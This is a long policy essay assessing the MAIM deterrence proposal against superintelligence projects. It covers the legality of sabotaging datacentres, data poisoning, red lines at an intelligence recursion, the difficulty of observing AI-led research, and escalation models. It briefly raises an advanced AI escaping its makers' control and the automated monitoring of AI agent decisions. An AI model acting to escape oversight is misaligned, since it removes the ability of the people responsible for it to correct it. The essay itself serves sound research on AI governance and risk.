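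Hendrycks was open about wanting this effect. He told Frazier and colleagues that the main task was "socializing" the idea, and that he had been in Washington the week before to discuss it, including with a visit to the Eisenhower building, which houses White House staff. He hoped that when AI became a more urgent concern, officials would already have a well-understood strategy available. This is a normal ambition for policy research, but it fits poorly with the claim that the paper only describes what exists.

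The paper might do harm in several ways. It could give a government that already wants to attack a rival's technology industry a respectable reason to do so. Officials who would once have dismissed an attack on a datacentre may consider it because it now appears on a list of options. A Chinese planner who first read about the idea in the paper, or in TIME, would have had a new reason to hide and fortify China's datacentres, or to prepare attacks on American ones. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were arguing that everyone should assume Chinese analysts were as alert to these matters as American ones. That may well be true, but publicity about the idea could be part of the reason.

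The TIME article presenting MAIM also doesn't mention inspections, joint off-switches or building datacentres away from cities, which are supposed to make MAIM safe. A reader who met MAIM only there would learn about the sabotage and little about how to keep it limited. It is plausible that governments would use MAIM to justify attacks, but neither Mazarr nor Wildeford and Delaney point to one that has.

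The best answer to all this is that incentives to attack are more dangerous when nobody discusses them. If superintelligence would frighten rival governments into attacking, keeping quiet leaves the fear in place and removes the chance to manage it. Each side would have to guess what the other would tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja call this "unstructured preemption" and think states are heading towards it if they do nothing. They complain that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that belong to any race for superintelligence, such as an attack based on poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best systems.

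A similar argument appears in the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty under which states could use force as a last resort against countries that try to build superintelligence. The notes acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. The draft treaty makes them explicit, partly because clear incentives deter better, and partly because the text can then say when force is acceptable, which can help prevent its misuse.

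This case against silence seems strong, but it leaves open which expectations governments should spread. Publicising sabotage is much easier to defend when the limits on it get as much attention as the threat. Under the draft treaty, the states that threaten force are bound by the same ban as the state they threaten, and the text that permits force also restricts it. A magazine article urging one country to warn its rivals doesn't bind that country or restrict its use of force. Governments could also be open about restraint. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, which he calls a mirror image of MAIM. He doesn't expect the promises to remove all suspicion, since the two countries trust each other too little, but they would give both something to build on.

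### What the law on force allows

Lawyers had considered attacks on a rival's AI development before the term MAIM existed. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, based on a 2024 book chapter, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train its AI. Like Hendrycks and colleagues a year later, they say they are not advocating such an attack. Their work is some evidence against the charge that MAIM introduced the idea of these attacks. It also offers a way to test whether building superintelligence could be an act of war in any legal sense.

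Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other, whether or not it amounts to an "act of war". Corn and Jensen list three exceptions: the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises force, or a state defends itself under Article 51 against an armed attack that has happened or is imminent. The Security Council would be unlikely to authorise force against a leading AI power, because the United States, China and Russia can each veto its resolutions. A state that wanted to bomb a datacentre without consent would therefore have to claim self-defence.

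Anticipatory self-defence is a state's use of force before an enemy's attack arrives. The traditional legal test for it is named after the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. *Predictive defense systems and pre-emptive strikes under international law*, a guide from the commercial law firm ARROWS, summarises the test as requiring a threat that is imminent and overwhelming and leaves no alternative to force. The test roughly separates preemptive attacks from preventive ones, and MAIM is a plan for preventive sabotage.

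Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States, so self-defence is not available. They were writing about AI research in general, and a defender of MAIM could reasonably object that an intelligence recursion is different. The best legal argument for treating it differently is that if a recursion would put a rival permanently out of reach within a few months, those months might be the last chance to act. This matters because, according to ARROWS Law Firm, the core of the imminence requirement is still that the chance to defend oneself is about to disappear, even though terrorism and weapons of mass destruction have changed how lawyers interpret it.

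Even on that reading, there has to be an attack to defend against. A state that completes a superintelligence gains the power to attack but may never use it. If gaining the power were enough, the Soviet Union could have claimed a right in early 1945 to bomb Los Alamos, where American scientists were designing the atomic bomb. The danger of losing control of the AI fits the law even less well, because in that case the state building it isn't planning to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage a proportionate response, but proportionality limits the force a state may use once it has a right of self-defence and can't create that right. Other governments might treat a superintelligence project as an act of war, but a claim of self-defence very probably fails under the Charter as lawyers usually read it.

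The legal limits on cyberattacks are looser. Corn and Jensen concentrate on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading material in an AI system's training data so that the system gives distorted results. They doubt that this would count as a use of force, and they think most cyber operations probably wouldn't, including many that disrupt or disable something. Many lawyers do argue that Stuxnet was a use of force, but no state has made that claim.

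Sabotage that falls short of force may still break the rule against intervention, which bars a state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. For Corn and Jensen, whether an operation breaks this rule depends heavily on the attacker's aim. Corrupting data to dictate what China does, or to deprive it of a protected right, could be coercion, but a carefully limited operation that only slows Chinese research might break no rule at all. They stress that each case needs its own analysis and that there is very little state practice to guide it.

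On their analysis, the operation most likely to be lawful is small and quiet and makes no demand. Sabotage under MAIM is supposed to make rivals give up a project, and the threat deters them only if they know about it, so it looks much more like an attempt to dictate what they do. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also covers threats of force, so a government that announced it was ready to launch missiles at datacentres, as a clear escalation ladder might require, could breach the Charter before attacking anything. The basic threat behind MAD was easier to defend on this point because it was a threat to respond to an armed attack.

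A saboteur might instead defend the attack as a countermeasure, an act that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act. Corn and Jensen see little scope for this either, because in most cases a country that develops AI is not intervening in another state's affairs and so has committed no unlawful act to respond to.

The legal position of a datacentre changes once a war has begun. Iran reportedly hit Amazon datacentres in the Gulf with drones in March 2026, amid claims that commercial cloud services were supporting military targeting (Moffet and Travers, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026). Buzatu argues in *Bombing Clouds* (2026) that a commercial datacentre may in some circumstances be a legitimate military objective if it supports military uses of AI. The law on military objectives governs what each side may attack during a war. It doesn't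 permit anyone to start one, but an AI project with military customers could lose its civilian protection if war broke out for another reason.

Consent is the most promising way to make MAIM lawful. If states agreed in advance to joint off-switches, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, shutting down a project under that agreement would not violate the UN Charter. Article XII of the treaty against superintelligence proposed by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes much further. Members could use cyberattacks and military force against forbidden projects, and they would promise not to regard such attacks as aggression or retaliate for them. According to the proposal, Article 51 of the Charter already gives states a right of self-defence that may require preemptive action. That reading is contested, and if everyone shared it, the promise not to treat the attacks as aggression would hardly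 be necessary. The treaty would also permit attacks on countries that never joined and so never consented.

Hendrycks and Khoja also predict a change in norms. A few lawyers have argued for looser rules. Grimal and Pollard (2023) defend preemptive force against some grave threats that are not imminent, partly because they think AI systems could consider an attack's aftermath while planning it. They call their position "highly provocative". Governments have also sought looser rules. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States developed a doctrine of preventive self-defence that other countries and many lawyers disputed. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, a critical commentary on American operations against Iran in 2026, argues that the doctrine was at least an attempt at a legal argument, and accuses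 the US administration of having since abandoned the pretence.

If the restraints on force are weakening in this way, Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that governments will find it easy to justify sabotaging a superintelligence project. But any government could then invoke the looser rule, including one that feared a rival's new missile or growing industry. To limit the rule to superintelligence, states would need to agree on which AI projects it covered and be able to recognise them from outside.

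## Whether the forbidden activity can be defined and seen

David Abecassis published a checklist for judging deterrence schemes in April 2025, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence, though the essay gives only his own views. Abecassis drew on Mazarr's work and argued that deterrence needs seven conditions:

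1. The rival can't carry out the unwanted act without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It is believably able to carry out the threat.
5. It is believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival pays enough attention to costs and benefits for the threat to matter.

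The first three conditions concern the red line, and Abecassis considers them MAIM's main weakness. Conditions 4 and 5 depend partly on whether sabotage can stop an AI project, and 6 and 7 on whether the threat outweighs the prize.

He illustrates the scheme with Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond to a Chinese invasion, but the implied red line is the start of a large-scale attack. China can't invade without crossing that line, and everyone would see it happen. The first two conditions are met with almost no effort, so Washington can be vague about the third. An AI project has no step as clear and visible as a fleet leaving port.

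### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work and ask whether MAIM has them. They find four missing and three uncertain.

| What MAD relies on | The position under MAIM | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line, which is a nuclear attack | No single AI development marks the point at which to respond | Missing |
| Attacks are visible in time to react | A state may hide its project, and rivals may misjudge even an open one | Missing |
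| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods or attack with no clear operator | Missing |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Nobody knows what future AI attacks could destroy | Uncertain |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move elsewhere | Uncertain |
| Weapons don't launch themselves | An advanced AI may escape its makers' control | Uncertain |
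| Both sides understand the situation | Governments don't yet operate on MAIM's principles | Missing |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this criticism applies the wrong standard, because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. They add that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions were often strained in practice.

*Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* is right about retaliation, but that makes the first two rows of the table more important. Under MAD, a government had to detect missiles in flight, whereas under MAIM it has to judge research in progress inside a rival's companies and decide that it has become intolerable before anyone has been attacked.

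### Small steps towards the line

The clearest proposed red line is the intelligence recursion. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks described it as a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expected it to take months and to be noticeable enough to disrupt.

A developer can approach this line gradually. Strategists call it "salami slicing" when a state takes what it wants in steps too small to justify a response. Abecassis expects AI development to look like this, as do Wildeford and Delaney. Even without a deliberate strategy, a company might let AI write its code, then run its experiments, then choose them, while staff check a little less at each stage. Each change would look like an ordinary gain in productivity, and a rival that had tolerated the last one would struggle to justify an attack over the next. The word "fully" also leaves a loophole, because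 the company could claim it had never crossed the line if one employee still signed off each new generation of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors an indisputable case of the forbidden activity. That seems right given their premises, and a prohibition can be useful even if some cases are unclear. But much of the speed-up in AI development could come before that point, while people are still nominally in charge.

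### Drawing the line earlier

A state could instead draw the line at AI capable of running a recursion, before anyone uses it that way. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists "critical capabilities" that might serve as this line, including autonomous AI research and highly sophisticated cyberattack. Abecassis gives three reasons why such lines are hard to use.

AI capabilities tend to advance together. A developer trying to build a better programming assistant will probably also get a system that is better at AI research, because that research consists largely of programming. A rule against building the research system would therefore also forbid the programming assistant, which is among the industry's most ordinary commercial products. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the benefits of AI while giving up only the destabilising projects, which would be difficult under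 such a broad rule.

Developers also can't predict what they are about to build. For example, Abecassis notes that companies have been unable to forecast how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. A government can't reliably stay behind a line if its own engineers don't know whether the next training run will cross it.

Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run, through further training or "scaffolding", which is software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. A model might pass an inspection and gain forbidden capabilities three months later, without any large new training run for a rival to notice.

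Hendrycks avoids some of this difficulty by making the red line an activity. A rule that concerns only what a model's owner is doing doesn't require anyone to forecast what the model will be able to do. The drawback is that the line is very close to what it is meant to prevent.

### How much warning a recursion would give

In nuclear negotiations, "breakout" time is how long a country would need to get from permitted activity to a bomb. Abecassis thinks the breakout time for AI could be extremely short. A company might use AI for autonomous software development, which is acceptable, and soon afterwards have a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A state that waits for a recursion to begin before responding is acting almost as late as it can.

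Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean a recursion lasting days or weeks, and reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They say that would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it, and that if it didn't, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line with a wider safety margin.

If a recursion took months, a rival would have more time to stop it, but its intelligence service would first have to notice the recursion and convince the leadership, which would then have to choose a response and carry it out. Under the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues treat as their cautious case, three months of delay would give the project two and a half years of progress at the old pace. MAIM works best if a recursion is fast enough to be worth stopping but leaves rivals time to act. Nothing rules this out, and a tenfold speed-up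 sustained for a year would fit, but nobody has yet observed a recursion, and a government would have to bet its security on the speed of the first one.

### What a rival can see from outside

Even a clearly defined ban is useless if nobody can tell when a rival has broken it. Jason Ross Arnold examines this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), one of the more detailed criticisms of Hendrycks's proposal. It was published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits.

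Arnold begins with the two ways an observer can be wrong. In a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is racing to superintelligence, and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud computing scheme. In a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model design and China gets superintelligence first. Either mistake could be disastrous, and trying harder to avoid one makes the other more likely.

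He gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. The first is that observers may watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and datacentres are the easiest signs of progress to track, but new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold thinks governments should also track talent and energy.

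As evidence for concentrating on hardware, Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests. But a correlation across models of vastly different sizes is little help in comparing two leading developers with similar amounts of hardware, and a rival would most want to measure the gap between the leaders.

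Arnold's second reason is that a breakthrough could happen and be used before a rival clearly understood it. Both governments would know this, and one with alarming but incomplete information would have to choose between waiting for more and attacking at once. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side tries to attack first because it expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough.

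Arnold's third reason is that the work is spread out. At least a dozen American companies develop frontier models, some at several sites, and more do so in allied countries. Arnold thinks China has the easier job, because security at American companies is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. Many leading Chinese companies publish their models, which gives the United States some visibility, but their laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help once development becomes less centralised. Arnold objects that these inspectors don't exist yet and may not until after the dangerous stage has begun.

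Fourth, spying can itself cause trouble. A side that copies a rival's files to gauge its progress can also use them to catch up, and the rival can't tell which was intended. Each side would have reason to hide its work and to spread false information that makes it look further behind than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold their general reply, that any race to superintelligence carries such dangers. That is a good answer to the worry about sudden breakthroughs, but it is less convincing about secrecy. Arnold points out that the threat of sabotage gives a country more reason to conceal a successful project, even though its rivals need to be able to see such projects.

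### Threats to win inspections, and inspections to aim threats

Inspections are the obvious remedy, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win them.

Abecassis thinks this is circular. Suppose Washington threatens to sabotage any Chinese project that crosses a certain line. The threat has force only if Washington can tell when a project has crossed it. If Washington needs inspectors for that, the threat is weak until they arrive, and a weak threat gives China little reason to admit them.

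Abecassis sees one way around this problem, which is to threaten targets that Washington can already see, such as ordinary datacentres or targets unrelated to AI. He describes this as apparently unprecedented and close to blackmail, which states have good reason to resist. Even if the threat worked, the United States would have to scrutinise any information China handed over under duress.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states begin with what they can already do alone, spying and sabotage, and add verification later. Espionage would not need to reveal everything. It might give a rival enough information to raise specific suspicions about a datacentre, and a government with nothing to hide there might prefer to allow an inspection.

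This makes the problem less circular, at least while AI companies remain easy to spy on. It works less well on a government that is hiding a recursion, since that government gains by refusing. Innocent governments may also refuse, for fear of losing trade secrets, so a refusal wouldn't prove that a government is hiding one.

### Whether the line has to be precise

Hendrycks and Khoja also question whether deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals appear unwilling to test it. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" also constrain behaviour without defining the word. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to sabotage anyone who reaches "AGI" would be too vague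 to give rivals a usable idea of what to avoid.

These examples show that a threat can work without a sharp threshold, but neither is much like an AI project. When a power grid goes down, everyone knows it and the only doubt is whether the outage is bad enough to warrant retaliation, whereas a rival may not know that a recursion has begun. The word "reasonable" works in law because a court decides afterwards what it meant. No court has authority over both the United States and China, so each would apply its own reading.

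Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to reduce the ambiguity by talking to each other. A state might begin with a loose warning about autonomous research, then explain how it would respond to particular developments as they came up. This is probably their best reply to the problem of small steps, because officials who met regularly could object to each step as it happened without having to foresee them all. But the two governments would have to keep talking about their most sensitive technology and believe some of what they heard.

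If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja would use early sabotage as the warning. Covert sabotage works badly for this, because a company that blames faulty chips for a failed training run does not know it has been warned.

### The recursion line against the evidence of 2026

When Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their paper, the line between AI-assisted and autonomous research was mostly hypothetical. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

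According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. In over 90 percent of the work, AI either led the work or did large parts of it under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous.

OpenAI made a comparable claim that month in a post called *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. The company is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, and says that it is making strong progress, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

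This partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja. According to both companies, nobody had crossed the recursion line, and Epoch's scale gives governments a definition of full autonomy that they could adopt. But progress toward that line was about as gradual as the critics had predicted. Claude's share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and no single week in that period would have given Beijing an obvious reason to act.

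The number of AI agents no longer shows whether a project has crossed Hendrycks's red line either. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, three times as many as in the paper's example of a recursion. Human supervision still kept them short of the red line, but the amount of supervision can vary. Automated systems checked over a billion agent decisions that month, Mint reports, and a second set of automated checks passed about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week to people. Staff also supervised the agents in the course of their work, but satellite images can't show how closely.

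### How fast the research is going

A rival would fear the speed of progress, which the share of work that AI leads does not measure. Anthropic's published estimates for 2026 stopped short of a sustained doubling in speed. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In September it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document that accompanies the model, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

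METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside the company for much of this time, from 12 August to 29 October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty.

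METR's estimate depends heavily on its method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The evidence doesn't establish a doubling beyond doubt, but it makes the more modest estimates of August and September hard to treat as reassurance.

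METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a foreign government that counted chips and datacentres would have missed it, much as Arnold feared. The acceleration was also clearest in models that Anthropic had not released, and thezvi notes that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed.

A company and its evaluator can also disagree about whether the company has crossed its own threshold. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa writes that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private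 version of its report than in the public one. Rival governments are unlikely to agree on whether a developer has crossed a threshold if people with internal data and a written definition can't.

A recursion line drawn at full autonomy may also be too late. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. The same criticism applies to this line, because the doubling METR estimated came mainly from AI assisting human researchers, which the line permits.

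### Dependence on what companies publish

Almost everything outsiders know about how much AI is speeding up AI development comes from the AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the evidence depends on "patchy, voluntary releases" and warns that extreme intelligence explosions may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Anthropic, one of those companies, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that public tests can't reveal how large the speedup is.

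Better measurements are possible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital, since a company that automates its research should spend relatively less on people. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish figures like its own (Yeni Şafak, *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*) and plans to give outside evaluators access close to that of its employees (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Governments that wanted verification could build on either practice. But a company that publishes voluntarily can stop, and it has most reason to do so when its results become alarming.

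METR's assessment also shows how commercial secrecy may hinder inspectors. Anthropic invited METR in, yet METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His reasoning is sensible, and a Chinese company could give American inspectors the same explanation.

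A rival government can spy, so it doesn't depend entirely on published information. Hendrycks and colleagues write that an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service, is enough to spy on most AI companies. Anthropic compiled its index from Slack messages and other internal records, so a foreign agency that could read them might have followed the same trend months earlier.

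It would also have found the informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff rated their own productivity. The Indian Express reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An analyst in Beijing who saw the polls but not METR's interviews could have believed that a recursion was already under way.

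## Whether the threat would deter or escalate

A government that suspects a rival of starting a recursion can attack on weak evidence or wait until an attack may no longer work. In their RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that this choice would make MAIM dangerous and that the threat might not stop a determined state. Wildeford and Delaney built on the commentary in their critique.

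### The RAND commentary

Rehman and his co-authors worry most about premature attacks. They doubt that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for striking. Each side would study the other's work with near-paranoid intensity and have many chances to misread it. Mazarr repeats their warning that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

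The danger is greater because a state that waits may lose its chance to act. Under MAD, a leader who received a doubtful warning could wait, since enough submarines would survive to retaliate. But under MAIM, a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could use it to stop them, which Mazarr describes as a veto over the other side's strategy. This gives the racing state a reason to hurry and its rivals a reason to attack sooner, so neither has much time to check whether an alarm is real.

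Rehman and his co-authors also doubt that the threat would deter a state that fully believed it. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that the loss from halting an AI programme is "essentially the same" as the loss from a maiming attack, because the state loses the programme either way. If losing the programme is the only penalty, the state has little reason to halt it.

These objections are compatible. A threat can be too weak to stop a racing state and still tempt its rivals into an attack.

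### What a racing state stands to lose

An example with invented numbers helps test the argument about costs. Suppose a government can race for superintelligence or hold back. Holding back leaves it where it is, which counts as zero. If it races and succeeds, it gains B. If rivals sabotage the project, it loses the project and suffers a further loss K, such as wrecked power plants, lost trade or a war. The chance that rivals attempt sabotage and succeed is p.

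On average, racing is worth (1 − p) × B − p × K. A government that goes by averages will hold back only if p is greater than B / (B + K). With B set at 100, the threshold depends on K as follows:

| Loss beyond the project (K) | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing short of certainty |
| 10 | Above 0.91 |
| 100 | Above 0.5 |

The first row shows the RAND objection. If the racing state has only the project to lose, it will race even if sabotage is 99 percent likely, because a 1 percent chance of success is better than none.

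But K is rarely zero for a project that has not started. A government that loses its datacentres to sabotage also loses the money it spent on them, which it could have kept by never building them. The objection therefore applies best to a nearly complete project. Still, even a K of a trillion dollars might be small compared with lasting dominance over every other country.

K also depends on what the rivals demand. Rehman and his co-authors compare losing the programme with halting AI development, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to give up only destabilising projects. A state that complied would keep a large and profitable AI industry. If defying its rivals put that industry at risk, the state could lose much more than the project. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want attackers to spare ordinary AI services. More precise sabotage makes war less likely, but it also weakens the threat,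 because the racing state has less to lose beyond the forbidden project.

The calculation so far assumes that a government loses nothing by holding back. If it expects its rival to win the race in that case, it suffers a loss F from restraint, and the same loss if it races and sabotage stops it. The threshold then becomes (B + F) / (B + F + K), so fear of losing has the same effect as adding F to the prize B. With B, F and K all at 100, the chance that sabotage succeeds must be above 0.67 to deter the government, up from 0.5 without F.

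This is a good argument for making the threat mutual. If sabotage would stop the rival's project too, F falls towards zero and restraint becomes easier to accept. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that racing states try to slow their opponents while speeding up their own work, whereas mutual deterrence slows both sides.

It is more sensible to assume that the prize is large but finite, since governments do forgo large gains to avoid wars. If the prize were infinite, as talk of total dominance or unlimited abundance suggests, no finite K could deter anyone. But an infinite prize would also imply that the rival faces an infinite loss and has to attack on the faintest suspicion, and that losing control of the AI would be an infinite loss for the racing state.

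Leaders don't always choose the option with the best expected outcome. Abecassis thinks risk-averse leaders might hold back from a project that would probably fail, even if the possible gain was large enough to justify the risk on average. This would make MAIM's threat of sabotage more likely to deter them. But he also thinks fear or ambition could push leaders to take risks they would normally refuse, and that deep uncertainty could encourage either caution or worst-case thinking.

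Delaney notes that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States. Abecassis suggests that the government might let them continue for fear that intervening would ruin its chance of winning. A company's directors have strong reasons to care about their own datacentres, but a war would harm the whole country. A threat of wider punishment might therefore not deter the people who decide how fast to develop AI.

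### From denial to punishment

A threat of denial works only if the sabotage is likely to succeed. Abecassis expects sabotage to impose delays and costs without guaranteeing that a project will fail, and he doubts that a delay would deter a state that thought its survival was at stake. He thinks rivals would probably have to add broader punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI or general hostilities.

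In the illustration, the punishment, K, has to grow quickly as sabotage becomes less reliable. If the prize is 100 and sabotage has a 60 percent chance of working, K has to exceed about 67. At 30 percent it has to exceed 233, and at 10 percent, 900. These figures assume that rivals punish a state only if its project has failed. Smaller threats would be enough if rivals punished it earlier, before the project had succeeded or failed. Rivals could not count on punishing a state after it had succeeded, because a superintelligence might protect it.

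If Abecassis is right, the lower rungs of the escalation ladder would not by themselves deter a determined state, so the threat would depend on the highest rungs, which everyone most wants to avoid. Nuclear-armed states can threaten very large losses, but these threats are hard to believe because carrying them out could destroy the state that made them.

Kluth's Bloomberg Opinion column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* retells an image from Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of Cold War nuclear strategy. Two enemies hold matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but each can still threaten the other by doing things that raise the risk of an accidental fire. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

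The middle rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder could work in the same way. Both governments might be able to tolerate an open cyberattack on a datacentre, but it would frighten them because neither could be sure what would follow. That uncertainty makes a weak threat more effective, but it also creates a risk of war. If both sides knew that escalation would stop at cyberattacks, they would be safer, but a determined state would have less to fear.

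### When a rival would attack

The illustration can also cover the rival's decision whether to attack. Let q be the rival's confidence that the project is a real bid for dominance, s the chance that sabotage would stop it, L the loss the rival would suffer if a real bid went ahead, and E its expected loss from retaliation if it attacks. The rival expects to gain from attacking if q × s × L is greater than E.

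Suppose s is 0.5 and L is 100. If E is 20, the rival attacks once it is more than 40 percent confident that the bid is real. If E falls to 5, the threshold drops to 10 percent.

Wildeford and Delaney think that E could be enormous, because states can deter maiming attacks as they deter other attacks. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which by their account said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would therefore risk nuclear war by hacking an American AI project, and would probably risk more by firing missiles at a datacentre. Its leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

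Even a small chance of nuclear war can outweigh everything else. If the rival would lose 5,000 in such a war, in the same units, a 1 percent chance of it makes E equal to 50. With s at 0.5 and L at 100, an attack is never worth more than 50, so the rival would have no reason to attack even if it were certain about the project.

That result assumes that domination by a rival is one-fiftieth as bad as nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues treat domination as a threat to national survival, so they would set L much higher. With L at 5,000, the rival would attack once it was more than 2 percent confident. Nobody knows how Chinese or American leaders would compare the two outcomes, and much of the disagreement over whether states would attack comes from different assumptions about this comparison.

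Hendrycks and Khoja believe that vague American threats of nuclear retaliation deter cyberattacks. If they are right, the threats also give American AI projects some protection, at least against attacks that do enough damage to the country's infrastructure. A saboteur would have to keep the damage below a level that nobody has defined.

### What cheaper sabotage does

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better cyberattacks, which would make the threat more believable because a government that expected little retaliation would be more willing to carry it out. Such a government would also be willing to act on weaker evidence.

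Suppose an intelligence agency estimates a 25 percent chance that a datacentre is running a forbidden project. A government that expects 20 units of harm from retaliation would wait, but one with cyber options that reduce the harm to 5 would attack. If the agency's estimates are sound, three out of four such attacks would hit a project that was not a bid for dominance. At probabilities just above the 10 percent threshold for attacking, nearly nine out of ten would.

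A mistaken cyberattack does much less damage than a mistaken missile strike, so more mistakes would not necessarily cause more total harm. Quiet attacks may also be less likely to work. If s fell to 0.2, a government facing a cost of 5 would need to be more than 25 percent confident before it attacked. The greater danger is that the attacker misjudges the cost E, which depends on how the victim chooses to respond. A government that expects a cost of 5 when the real cost is 20 will launch attacks that it would have rejected had it known the real cost.

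Katzke and Futerman (2024) made a similar argument before the MAIM paper, in *The Manhattan Trap*. They noted that non-nuclear options could make a preemptive strike more likely, because the attacker might expect them not to provoke full-scale retaliation. The attacker could hope to contain the fighting because both sides would want to avoid nuclear war. That hope may well be justified, but a state that acted on it could still start a nuclear war.

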